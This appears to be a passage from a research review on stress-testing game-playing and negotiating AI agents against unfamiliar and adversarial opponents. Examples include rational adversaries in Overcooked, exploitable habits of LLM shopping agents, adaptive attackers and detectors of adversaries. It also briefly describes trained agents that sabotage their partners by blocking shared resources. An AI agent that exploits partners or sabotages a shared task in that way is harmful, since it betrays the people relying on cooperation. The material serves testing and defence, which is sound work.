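The agent can raise J by lowering m, and the partner by lowering p. If p starts at 30% and m at 50%, and both learn in tiny steps at the same rate, p reaches zero while m is still 40%. As in the market game, the agent then has no reason to improve. An opponent with the reward −J would instead learn to cause the situation more often, and m would fall to zero.

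Niklas Lauffer and colleagues describe this problem in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*. Policies trained by self-play in a cooperative game avoid exposing each other's weaknesses, because doing so would lower both players' reward.

Cooperative partners also settle on private conventions. If a task has k equally good ways to coordinate and each pair of agents settles on one at random, every agent gets a perfect score with its training partner but coordinates with agents from other pairs only 1/k of the time.

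Many such conventions are possible in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and may give only a few hints about colours and numbers. One pair might learn that a hint about red also means "play your newest card", while another uses it to mean "keep that card". Both codes can work well, but a player from the first pair would misread a partner from the second.

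In Overcooked, a simulated kitchen, the conventions concern how the cooks move and divide the work. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, and deliver it in a dish for 20 points. Lauffer and colleagues trained self-play agents in several kitchens, five with a small bonus for varied actions and five with a larger one. In a kitchen where one cook has to pass ingredients to the other, agents from the same group generally worked well together, but agents from different groups were completely incompatible.

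A tester who paired only agents from the same group would have concluded that they cope well with strangers. Agents trained the same way can independently arrive at the same convention, so a good score between them doesn't show that either could adapt to a different convention.

The effect was weaker in Hanabi than earlier research suggested. Lauffer and colleagues used smaller versions of the game, with three or four colours. Separately trained self-play agents cooperated much better when they had trained with the larger bonus. The smaller game may leave less room for private codes. The agents also had no memory of earlier moves, which may have kept them from developing specialised strategies.

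### Unit tests for a kitchen partner

Programmers often check software with unit tests, which run a program on particular inputs and compare the output with the correct answer. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021) applied this idea to Overcooked agents meant to work with people. They wrote ten kinds of test in three categories.

| What is unusual | Example | What the agent must do |
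|---|---|---|
| The state of the kitchen | A finished soup is sitting on the counter | Pick it up and deliver it |
| The partner's behaviour at that moment | The partner wants to deliver a soup, but the agent is in the way | Move aside |
| The partner's behaviour over time | The partner stands still or moves at random | Take over the partner's tasks |

The researchers kept only situations where a person could easily tell what the agent should do. They made several versions of each test with slightly different starting positions, because a trained agent may pass one version and fail another. Each score is the share of successes over 50 runs.

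Tests with real people were too noisy to be useful without a very large number of games. They can also miss rare problems. A situation that comes up once in 1,000 games, for example, has about a 90% chance of not coming up in a study of 100 games.

Knott and colleagues trained their agents with two kinds of simulated human: a network that imitated recorded human play, and a hand-designed planner that chose among tasks such as fetching an onion and had settings that made it more or less human-like. They compared each agent's unit-test scores with its average reward with 20 held-out partners, ten of each kind.

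No trained agent scored above 65% on the unit tests. Higher scores were possible, since the planner scored 86%, 95% and 75% in the three categories at its most capable settings. Tests in the third category were meant to require memory of the partner's earlier behaviour, but the planner scored 75% on them with almost no memory, which suggests that they don't measure quite what was intended.

The simulated humans themselves show most clearly how far the two measures can disagree. These are the results for the best imitation network and for a planner with settings fitted to human play:

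| Simulated human | Unusual kitchen | Unusual partner | Unusual partner over time | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation network | 21% | 45% | 29% | 71.8 |
| Planner | 81% | 74% | 53% | 77.7 |

The planner's average reward was only 8% higher than the imitation network's, but the planner passed almost four times as many of the tests with an unusual kitchen. The imitation network had learned to copy people in the situations they usually reach, and average reward mostly measures performance in those situations.

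Unit-test scores and average reward also diverged when training games started from positions in recorded human games. Unit-test scores rose in almost every category, while average reward stayed the same for agents trained with imitation networks and fell for agents trained with planners. A developer who looked only at average reward would have seen no reason to make this change, or would have rejected it. Lan and colleagues had similarly found that simulated robots fell less often in unfamiliar positions after training from several strangers' states.

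Training with both kinds of simulated human, rather than with imitation networks alone, had the reverse effect: average reward rose considerably, but unit-test scores hardly changed. Reward probably rose because the 20 held-out partners were themselves an equal mix of the two kinds. Almost all of the increase came from one of the four kitchens.

These disagreements don't prove that the unit tests are the better measure, because the tests give a rare situation as much weight as a common one, and Knott and colleagues chose which situations to include. They found some of them by watching and playing with trained agents, so the tests partly reflect those agents' weaknesses. But the tests show what went wrong, which an average reward can't do.

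### When the adversary sabotages the task

Training an opponent to beat a fixed policy exposed weaknesses in simulated robots and Go programs that nobody had thought to test for. With a cooperative policy, the equivalent is to train a partner to minimise the shared reward, which the partner can do by wrecking the task. In Overcooked, as Knott and colleagues point out, it could stand at the delivery counter so that no soup ever arrives, and the score would be zero however good the other cook was.

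A small game modelled on one by Lauffer and colleagues shows the problem. Both players receive the number in the table.

| | Partner plays C | Partner plays D | Partner plays E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent plays A | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Agent plays B | 0 | 1 | −1 |

If the agent always plays A, an unrestricted adversary plays E and both players get −1. Playing B instead wouldn't help, so we can't judge the agent's choice from this result.

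Lauffer and colleagues allow the adversary to use only policies that are rational for some partner. Let u(π, σ) be the shared reward when the victim plays π and the adversary plays σ, and let BR(π′) be the set of best responses to a policy π′. The adversary then looks for the policy σ that solves

min_σ u(π, σ), subject to σ ∈ BR(π′) for some π′

The policy π′ can be any policy a partner might have, not only the victim's. The adversary cannot play E, because C or D always gives at least 0, which makes E a bad choice with every partner. It can play D, because D is the best response to B. Against an agent that always plays A, the adversary plays D, and both get 0. This result is useful because the agent could have done better by sometimes playing B. An agent that plays A and B equally often averages 0.5 with every rational partner, which is the most any agent can guarantee.

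In a two-player zero-sum game, requiring the opponent to be rational changes nothing, because the opponent that hurts the victim most is already playing a best response to the victim.

In a large game, a computer can't check every π′. The rational policy gradient method gives the adversary a training partner called a manipulator. The adversary learns only to cooperate well with the manipulator, while the manipulator learns to give it habits that will work badly with the victim. The manipulator does this by estimating how a change in its own behaviour would alter the adversary's next learning step. The adversary also trains a little with the victim, so that it doesn't fail merely because the victim is unfamiliar. The researchers discard the manipulator after training.

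### What rational adversaries found

In a small Overcooked kitchen, a self-play policy scored 240 with a copy of itself but only 4.6 with a rational adversary. At 20 points per soup, that is a fall from twelve soups per game to about one every four games. The self-play policy relied on both cooks moving around each other clockwise, but the adversary had learned to go anticlockwise, so they blocked each other and neither gave way.

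Going anticlockwise is a reasonable habit, so this is much better evidence of a weakness than a blocked delivery counter would be. However, a partner with a reasonable habit may still be stubborn about it. A person would probably step aside after a few collisions, so 4.6 probably understates how well the policy would do with people.

The policy's dependence on one direction was avoidable. Lauffer and colleagues also trained pairs of agents to do well with themselves but badly with each other, a common way to produce a diverse set of partners. With rational policy gradient, the agents scored 240 both with themselves and with each other in this kitchen. Agents trained with two earlier methods scored 220 and 240 with themselves but 2 and 1.25 with each other. They scored low together because they stood in front of the plate dispenser to keep their partners from finishing a dish, not because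 their conventions were incompatible.

Another experiment compared several attacks on fixed policies. Two agents collected red or green coins and earned reward for collecting the same colour, but neither could see where the other was. One rational adversary tried to minimise the victim's reward. The other tried to maximise regret, defined here as the reward a fixed reference agent would get with the adversary minus the reward the victim gets. This second adversary therefore gains nothing by acting in a way that no agent can work with.

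| Victim's training | Reward in training | With unrestricted adversary | With rational adversary | With regret-seeking rational adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 0.98 | 0.0 | 0.96 | 0.16 |
| Against a rational adversary | 0.65 | 0.0 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| Against a regret-seeking rational adversary | 0.93 | 0.0 | 0.85 | 0.84 |

The unrestricted adversary reduced every victim's score to zero by collecting no coins, so testing with it could not distinguish a good partner from a bad one. The regret-seeking adversary exposed a serious weakness in the victim trained by self-play, and training against rational adversaries mostly removed that weakness.

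The ordinary rational adversary aimed only to lower the victim's reward, yet it found almost no weakness in the self-play victim. Its search missed a permitted partner that lowered the reward to 0.16. A rational adversary's result, like a trained opponent's in Go or poker, therefore gives only a lower bound on the victim's weakness.

### What counts as unfamiliar for a language model?

Language models now negotiate, trade and play games on people's behalf. Developers first train a model on large amounts of text and then usually use reinforcement learning on tasks they don't fully disclose. An outside tester therefore can't list the opponents the model trained against or say how often it faced each one.

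This weakens the argument from training coverage. In the market game, one could prove that training never corrected the incumbent's response to entry, but nobody outside the developer can prove the same about a language model's response to a bluffing seller. The distinction between on-path and off-path situations also becomes less useful, because a language model's situation includes the whole conversation so far. A seller who rewords an offer creates a different situation, so nearly every long conversation is literally new, and the model's behaviour depends mostly on how well it generalises.

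A tester can still call a counterpart unfamiliar in a narrower sense, if the people who built or tuned the agent had no chance to practise against it. The tester can also measure how much a counterpart can gain from a fixed agent without knowing how the agent was trained. But when such a test exposes a bad response, the tester usually can't tell whether the response is left over from training or an untrained guess.

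A language model can also adapt during a game, because its input includes the other player's earlier moves. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (Kang, 2026) studies agents that learn to predict the other players and to respond well to those predictions. Kang proves that such agents eventually play close to a Nash equilibrium in a repeated game. The proof assumes that each agent's initial beliefs give some weight to how the others really play, and it excludes games such as rock-paper-scissors.

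The guarantee applies only to the course of play that occurs, not to how the agents would respond to a move that nobody makes. A new counterpart also starts a new course of play, and a short negotiation may end before the agents have learned enough. Kang cites several experiments in which cooperation between language models was fragile and changed with the opponent or with small differences in the instructions.

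### Models trained to negotiate

The problem of unknown opponents is smaller when researchers do the last stage of training themselves. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a buyer with 30 billion weights to bargain over 802 products. The seller was a fixed copy of the model the buyer started from, so the buyer learned against a single opponent. If the buyer's budget is B, the seller's cost is C and they agree on a price P, the buyer's reward is

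reward = (B − P) / |B − C|

If the buyer's budget is $50 and the seller's cost is $30, a price of $35 gives the buyer a reward of 15/20 = 0.75. Walking away gives 0, and offering more than the budget gives −1. The training program also blocked any seller reply that went below cost, so the buyer couldn't learn to profit from such mistakes.

The untrained model opened with offers close to its full budget. During the first 12 rounds of training it learned to open much lower, and many negotiations then ended without a deal. From about round 20 it learned to persuade the seller and make concessions, and its results improved again.

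Liu and colleagues report that the trained buyer got better prices than models more than ten times its size. It also did well against stronger sellers it had not met in training and against sellers instructed to be hostile. Training against one opponent produced a narrow policy in Orsula's air hockey experiment, but this result is a good counterexample to the idea that it always does. The range of products and the model's earlier training on text may have supplied the variety that the single seller lacked. A seller instructed to be hostile is much like a scripted opponent, so its failure to beat the buyer is weaker evidence of robustness than the failure of a seller trained to beat it would be.

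Self-play win rates are no better a measure of progress for language models than they were in Territory Paint Wars. *Breaking the Impasse* (2026) compares methods for training language models by self-play in three games, including one where players trade five kinds of resource that each player values differently. It judges the methods by win rates against outside models, including Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite. But a method could score well by exploiting one outside model's habits, as Firoiu and colleagues' fighting-game agents did with the built-in computer player.

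### Cooperation with strangers in the Concordia contest

*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* describes a contest that applied Melting Pot's approach to language-model agents. The contest had five kinds of situation, including haggling over fruit, organising a strike and negotiating an alliance between two villages. All the agents used the same model, the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, and the 25 teams wrote only the program that managed its memory and reasoning. The final tests put the agents in 14 new scenarios with background characters that the teams had not seen.

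The agents averaged 0.426 on a scale from 0 (the worst possible result in each scenario) to 1 (the best). Only five did clearly better than a simple baseline agent. Scores were 10 to 20 percentage points lower in scenarios that required skills such as persuasion, negotiation or coordination.

Several teams said their agents scored much higher on the practice scenarios, and the organisers suggest those agents may have overfitted. The final tests changed both the setting and the other characters, so it isn't clear how much of the drop came from unfamiliar partners. The model also sometimes produced meaningless replies. It was a small model from 2024, so the scores are poor evidence of what current models can do.

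Changing the co-players also changed the ranking. Six agents, including the baseline, then played one another. The agent with the highest Elo rating in the main evaluation had the lowest in this playoff, while the agent in fourth place rose to first. The reversal is smaller than it sounds, because only 24 points had separated the two in the main evaluation, which gives the higher-rated agent an expected win rate of about 53%. Three other ranking methods placed the former leader fourth instead of last in the playoff, but all three put the same agent first.

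### A market full of agents

Microsoft's Magentic Marketplace shows how a counterpart can benefit from a simple habit. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, built a simulated market in which language models represent both customers and businesses. In the larger version, 100 customers look for particular dishes or building services among 300 businesses. A customer's agent searches for businesses, asks them questions, receives offers and pays for one. The customer's benefit is

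benefit = value × fit − price

Fit is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 otherwise. The value is twice the average price of the items, so an agent that buys the wrong thing loses its customer money.

When the search tool always supplied the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible total benefit. With an ordinary search tool, agents did worse as they received more results. Increasing the number of results from 3 to 100 reduced the total benefit by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (on its minimal reasoning setting) and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses however many they could choose from.

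The models also strongly preferred the first offer they received, accepting it in 60% to 100% of cases. In one test, GPT-4.1, the model least affected, chose the first offer 60% of the time and the third only 13%. A business's position in the search results made little difference to the leading models. Dishonest businesses misled some models much more easily than others.

A business could exploit this preference by replying faster instead of offering a better deal. The preference would be a triggerable blunder only if it made agents pass up better offers, since taking the first of several equally good offers doesn't hurt the customer. Bansal and colleagues suspect that it helps explain why more search results reduced the benefit, because a longer list makes it more likely that a poor offer arrives early. Sending agents the same good and bad offers in different orders would directly measure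 how much the preference hurts customers.

The businesses in these experiments did not learn from their results, so the experiments show the agents' habits but not how far a determined seller could exploit them. All the models date from 2025 or earlier.

### Do tournaments and adaptive attackers agree?

In *Enhancing Decision-Making with Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Fictitious Play*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) scored language-model strategies both in a tournament and against an opponent that adapts. They compared nine methods in 13 scenarios, including tic-tac-toe, simple poker, auctions and price negotiations. Each method produced a strategy in words before play began. The same model, Qwen3.5-35B, carried out all the strategies, so differences in results came from the strategies.

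In the tournament, each method played 16 matches per scenario against each of the other eight. For the second test, the researchers froze a strategy and had a language model attack it for ten rounds. In each round, the attacker played four matches and used the results to rewrite its own strategy. A method's score was its result in its worst round. They repeated the whole procedure eight times and averaged the results.

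In their own method, a model writes a strategy for each player, then repeatedly writes a better reply to a summary of the other players' past strategies. In a variant, the model replies only to the latest strategy.

| Method | Tournament score (rank) | Score against adaptive attacker (rank) |
|---|---|---|
| Replies to all past strategies | 0.533 (1) | 0.421 (1) |
| Reasoning about the other players' thinking | 0.527 (2) | 0.369 (3) |
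| Qwen3.5-35B, single attempt | 0.500 (3) | 0.355 (6) |
| Debate between several copies | 0.496 (4=) | 0.363 (4) |
| Qwen3-1.7B, single attempt | 0.496 (4=) | 0.359 (5) |
| Replies to latest strategy only | 0.491 (6) | 0.374 (2) |
| Self-reflection | 0.477 (7) | 0.348 (7) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, single attempt | 0.452 (8) | 0.316 (8) |
| GPT-5-nano, single attempt | 0.420 (9) | 0.309 (9) |

The two rankings largely agree, with the same method at the top and the same three at the bottom. The rank correlation is about 0.78, where 1 means identical order. The variant that replies only to the latest strategy moves the most, from sixth to second.

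That rise depends on one game, the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The variant ended up always defecting there, which an opponent can't exploit, and it scored 0.469 against the attacker, while no other method scored above 0.133. If the averages leave out this game, the variant comes seventh in both rankings, which then differ only by two swaps between neighbouring methods.

An adaptive attacker therefore added little to the tournament ranking in this study, unlike in poker and Go. The attacker may have been too weak to find serious flaws. It had 40 matches to learn from, while the adversary that beat KataGo played about a million training games. Most strategies had their worst result between rounds two and four, and then often recovered. Shen and colleagues attribute the recovery to overfitting by the attacker and conclude that ten rounds are enough for most methods. But a better attacker would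 have kept its most successful attack and improved it further, so the strategies can probably lose more badly than they did in these rounds.

Luck pushes the scores in the other direction, as it probably did in MADRID's search for football mistakes. If a player has a 50% chance of winning each game and plays ten rounds of four games, there is a 98% chance that it wins at most one game in at least one of those rounds, even if its opponent never adapts. Averaging over eight repetitions doesn't fully remove this effect. Replaying the attacker's best strategy in fresh matches would correct for it here too.

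## How should such tests be designed, and what do their results prove?

In Territory Paint Wars, a test against a random player exposed a serious weakness with almost no computing power, while finding the ring weakness in KataGo took a great deal. It therefore makes sense to start with tests that need little computing power, and to train adversaries once the policy has passed them.

### A procedure in five steps

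| Step | What to record |
|---|---|
| 1. List the situations that the training opponents leave out | How often each kind of move or position came up in training, including those that never did |
| 2. Run scripted opponents | The result against every script, the number of games, and the scores of a random player and of a policy trained against that script |
| 3. Force deviations | Each player's actions before, during and after the deviation, with an undisturbed run for comparison |
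| 4. Train adversaries against the frozen policy | Compute, number of training games, settings and random seeds tried, access to the victim, and the result of every adversary |
| 5. Fix the weakness and retest with freshly trained adversaries | Results against old and new adversaries, the new adversaries' budget, and results in ordinary play |

Testing can start with only the training records. A tester can't list every situation in a large game, but can count simple features, such as how fast the players moved or which prices they charged. If a speed or price never appears, the tester can script an opponent that uses it. TiZero's trouble with slow attackers, for instance, might have shown up early as a lack of them in its training matches. If the records are secret, as they usually are for language models, the tester can at least ask the builders which counterparts the agent practised against.

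Comparisons between two policies are more precise if both face the same starting positions and random events. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that operate networks, replays the same faults under each condition and examines the cases where the outcome changed. Suppose an original policy and a corrected one play from the same 1,000 positions, and the original loses 50 games while the corrected one loses 35. If these were two unrelated sets of games, luck would produce a gap that large about one time in ten. But if both policies lost from the same 30 positions, then the original alone lost from 20 others and the corrected policy alone lost from 5. A fair coin tossed 25 times would give such an uneven split only about 0.4% of the time.

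Step 4 is unnecessary if software can calculate the best response exactly. Otherwise, the tester should state the budget for training adversaries, including the search for good training settings. Gleave and colleagues chose their settings partly through a random search of 100 combinations in penalty shoot-outs and humanoid sumo. Tuning the settings on humanoids may be another reason their adversaries did poorly against the Ant robots.

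In step 5, testing against the old adversary shows only whether the fix works against the attack that prompted it. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, restarted simulated humanoids from every position that had led to a fall during training. This usually found a failure much sooner than random testing, but it found none for one of the five agents, which still fell from other positions. Some of the new adversaries should also start from a different point than the old one, because Tseng and colleagues found the gift attack on KataGo that way.

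### What a clean result is worth

Suppose a policy always loses after a certain unusual opening, and the test opponents play that opening once in 10,000 games. The probability that it never comes up in 1,000 test games is

(1 − 1/10,000)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90

The tester will therefore miss the problem about 90% of the time. The tester needs about 30,000 games to have a 95% chance of seeing the opening at least once.

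A test with no failures puts an upper limit on the failure rate. If the true rate is p, the probability of n games without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, which equals 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 games without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%. After 1,000, the limit falls to 0.3%. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the 3/n formula, often called the rule of three, to surgeons who had treated more than 30 patients without seeing a particular complication.

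The rule assumes that the games are independent. If a deterministic policy plays a deterministic script 1,000 times from the same starting position in an environment without randomness, the games are identical and count as one. A tester who sets a ceiling for each of ten opponents and wants 95% confidence that all ten ceilings hold also has to raise each from 3/n to about 5.3/n.

Most importantly, the ceiling applies only to the opponents in the test. More games against random and motionless blockers would never have revealed the simulated runner's weakness to a trained blocker. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends asking, when a study reports no harm, how thorough the methods for detecting harm were and how many patients the researchers studied for how long. The rule of three accounts only for the number of patients or, in these tests, the number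 of games.

Random testing also finds rare failures very slowly. A typical humanoid in Uesato and colleagues' experiments fell about once in 110,000 attempts at standing. A 95% chance of seeing a fall would take about 330,000 random tests, more than the number of attempts in its training. Uesato and colleagues also compared 50 copies saved at different points in training. After 500,000 random tests, 36 had never fallen, so the tests could not rank those 36.

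To find falls sooner, the researchers used data from earlier in training, when the robot was less reliable. They trained a second network on this data to predict which starting positions were dangerous, then tested the positions it rated most dangerous. In the median case, they expected to see a fall after 33 attempts instead of 110,000.

Choosing dangerous positions inflates the failure rate, but a tester can correct for this by giving each failure a weight:

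W = probability of the position in ordinary use / probability of the position in the test

For example, suppose a position comes up in 0.1% of ordinary games but in 100 of 1,000 tests, and the policy fails 40 of those 100. Each failure has a weight of 0.001 / 0.1 = 0.01, so this position adds 40 × 0.01 / 1,000 = 0.04% to the estimated failure rate. Using such weights, Uesato and colleagues needed 15,000 tests to estimate the humanoid's failure rate reliably to within a factor of three, while random testing needed 510,000.

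This method works only if the final policy fails in roughly the same ways as its earlier copies. The robots had no opponents, but in a game the tester would also need to know how often real opponents bring about each position, which is often the hardest thing to find out.

If an attack has several steps, a tester may check each step separately. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, work out what such tests prove about AI agents that attempt dangerous tasks, and similar reasoning could apply to an opponent's attack. Suppose a task has four steps, and in testing the agent fails all ten tries at each. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, the tester can be 97.5% confident that it has at most a 1% chance of completing the whole task, provided it gets no more than 169 tries at individual steps. That limit drops to 10 if the agent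 keeps its progress after a failure.

Both figures assume that the agent's chance of success at a step is never higher in real use than in the test, whatever has happened before. Testers can't check this with the test itself. For example, if two steps each succeed in 1% of games, both succeed in one game in 10,000 if they are independent, but in one in 100 if they succeed in the same games. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues also require testers to fix the number of tries and the rule for passing before they see any results.

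### When an attack fails

A policy can survive an attack because the attacker was badly trained. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, show how much an attack's success depends on the attacker's training settings. Their attackers slightly alter the readings that a simulated robot receives, whereas an opponent can affect those readings only by acting in the shared environment. But like adversarial opponents, these attackers learn against a frozen victim, so a poor search can miss a weakness in the same way.

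The researchers tested agents trained with six methods designed to resist such attacks. Each agent faced 1,296 attackers of one kind (432 combinations of settings with three random seeds each), 600 of a second kind and 432 of a third. Earlier studies they cite used between 30 and 216 attackers.

The strongest 5% of the 432 combinations overlapped little across the six methods, so the best settings against one agent were often poor against another. A tester who tunes an attack on one policy and reuses the settings on a second may therefore overestimate how robust the second one is.

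The kind of attack mattered too. One two-legged walking robot scored 5,781 points when not attacked. The strongest attacker of the first kind reduced its score to 4,701, the strongest of the second kind to 3,737, and the strongest of the third kind to 1,624. A tester who had tried only the first kind would have concluded that the robot was fairly robust.

Andam and colleagues also checked whether a smaller search would be enough. They tried 7, 14, 28 and 56 random combinations for one kind of attack against one type of agent. None of these searches found a stronger attack than the full search had, although the larger ones came closer. The full evaluation took about 8,300 processor-hours for each robot body, so many testers will have to run a smaller one. That is reasonable if they report how many combinations they tried.

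The researchers' own training method had the best worst-case score on all three robot bodies. But they also used the full set of attacks to choose the agents' training settings, which favours agents whose attackers happened to learn badly. Freshly trained attackers would probably lower the scores somewhat.

*RoAd-RL* (2026), which presents a software library for similar tests, also found that vulnerability depends heavily on both the policy and the environment, and that some common defences considerably reduce ordinary performance. The library does not yet support environments with several agents, so users have to build their own tests with opponents.

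### Mean, worst case or worst fraction?

After testing a policy against many opponents, the tester has to summarise the results. The table gives invented win rates for three policies against the same ten opponents.

| Policy | Win rates | Mean | Median | Worst case | Average of worst three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% against nine, 5% against one | 81.5% | 90% | 5% | 61.7% |
| B | 70% against all ten | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
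| C | 80% against seven, 20% against three | 62% | 80% | 20% | 20% |

Policy A has the highest mean and median, although one opponent beats it 95% of the time. Andam and colleagues found the same problem when they ranked five agents by their scores against 432 attackers. An agent with catastrophic failures ranked first by both mean and median, ahead of one that had none.

The average over the worst fraction, also called conditional value at risk, is a compromise between the mean and the worst case. The ranking of policies can depend on the fraction. Policy C beats A in the worst case, but A beats C on the average of the worst three. For the two-legged robot, Andam and colleagues' method did better than one rival on averages over the worst 2% of attackers or fewer, but worse on averages that included more. Testers should therefore choose the fraction in advance.

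The worst case is the most relevant score when opponents want to win and can learn from each other, because they will all adopt whatever works. For opponents that aren't trying to win, the mean over a realistic mix of them is a better forecast. An average over an attacker's training settings is harder to interpret, because many settings produce weak attackers and nobody expects real opponents to occur in the same proportions. The tester should replay the worst case in new games before reporting it, as with MADRID's football positions, to remove the effect of luck.

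### Finding the cause of a strange response

Four controls help to distinguish a learned response, an untrained guess and a triggered blunder.

| Control | Typical of a learned response | Typical of an untrained guess | Typical of a triggered blunder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide the opponent from the policy | The policy does worse | No consistent change | The policy does better |
| Reverse the deviation | The response changes to suit the new situation | The response has no clear relation to the change | The opponent stops gaining |
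| Have the adversary play a third player | Little information | Little information | The adversary loses |
| Retrain the policy from other random seeds | The response usually recurs | The response often varies | The blunder recurs if the training method causes it |

None of these results is conclusive. Hiding the opponent, as in the blinded-runner test, means feeding the policy made-up readings, which may be unfamiliar to it. The tester should therefore also hide a normal opponent, to see how much hiding alone hurts performance. Hiding the opponent also fails to detect blunders that depend on physical contact, such as tripping over a blocker.

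Reversing a deviation works best when a learned response would have a clear purpose, as in the pricing experiments with forced price rises.

Matches against the third player show whether the adversary is simply good at the game. *SUB-PLAY* (2024) cites the Go adversaries, which lose to amateurs, as evidence that such opponents give up general strength to exploit one victim. The third player should have learned the game differently from the victim, because similarly trained players may share the weakness, as KataGo and Leela Zero did.

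Retraining the policy usually takes the most compute, but it is the only one of the four controls that shows whether the response comes from the training method or from one particular run. Even a response that recurs in every run may not be learned, since networks of the same design can produce the same error against an unfamiliar opponent. Testing saved copies from earlier in training can help determine whether the response was learned.

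### Would anyone meet this opponent?

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues) distinguishes three goals of testing: finding any disturbance that makes a system fail, finding the most likely such disturbance, and estimating the probability of failure. The second and third goals require a model of how likely each disturbance is. Such a model can come from expert knowledge or real-world data, according to an article by Stanford AI Lab.

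Training an adversary only to win serves the first goal. A win proves that a winning opponent exists, but not that anyone is likely to play that way. To find a more likely failure, the tester could also reward the adversary for playing much as real opponents do.

The past frequency of a style of play is a good guide to its future frequency if opponents have no interest in making the policy fail, as most drivers have no interest in causing a collision. Rare failures can still matter if they are harmful enough. Uesato and colleagues imagine a company for which one crash outweighs the benefit of 100 million miles of safe driving. By the rule of three, the company would need about 300 million miles without a crash to be 95% confident that its cars are worth using.

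If opponents gain by winning, how often a situation arose in the past is a poor guide to how often it will arise in future. Large rings were rare in Go, but once Wang and colleagues had found the attack, people learned to carry it out by hand. The tester should therefore ask whether real opponents could make the adversary's moves, how much practice against the policy they would need, and what they would lose if an attempt failed.

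Gleave and colleagues assumed that the attacker could play unlimited games against the frozen victim. They argue that freezing the victim is realistic because developers of safety-critical systems normally validate a model and then stop training it, so that it doesn't develop new faults. Unlimited practice is less realistic if the policy's owner can limit the number of games or charge for them. Plotting the adversary's win rate against the number of training games would show how much protection such a limit gives.

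### Recognising adversaries during play

Detecting an adversarial opponent might also help defend a policy. In *Know Your Enemy*, Caulfield Curley, Mason and Mannion tested detection in the penalty shoot-outs from Gleave and colleagues' experiments. They trained classifiers to tell adversarial goalkeepers from normal ones, using either the kicker's observations or the activations of its network. The best standard classifier was right about 71% of the time from a single moment of play, while a network that processed the whole game in sequence was right about 98% of the time.

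During a game, the sequence network produced a score at every step, from 0 for adversarial to 1 for normal. The program averaged the last 35 scores and classified the goalkeeper as adversarial if the average fell below 0.05 or normal if it rose above 0.8. If the average stayed between those thresholds throughout, the program left the goalkeeper unclassified. With the kicker's observations as input, it correctly classified 90.4% of adversaries and 98.1% of normal goalkeepers, and left the rest unclassified. With the activations as input, it correctly classified 92.4% of adversaries but misclassified 4.8% as normal.

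After detecting an adversary, the kicker replaced the goalkeeper's actual position with the first one it had seen. This raised its average win rate against adversaries from 55.3% to about 72% with either input. A false alarm could lower the win rate, since blinded players do worse against normal opponents, but false alarms were rare in these games.

The adversaries had not trained to avoid detection, so these figures probably overstate how well detection would work against a determined attacker. Caulfield Curley and colleagues suggest penalising an adversary during training whenever its behaviour is distinguishable from a normal player's. They also mention that another team built stronger attackers by giving them access to the victim's observations and actions.

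*Adaptive Opponent Policy Detection in Multi-Agent MDPs* (2024) presents a method that detects when an opponent switches strategy during play. The method then reuses a response prepared for one of a fixed set of known opponents, so it has no prepared response to an entirely new adversary. Whether or not the opponent is known, the detector and its reaction are part of the policy's behaviour, so a tester should freeze them together with the policy and train new adversaries against the combination.
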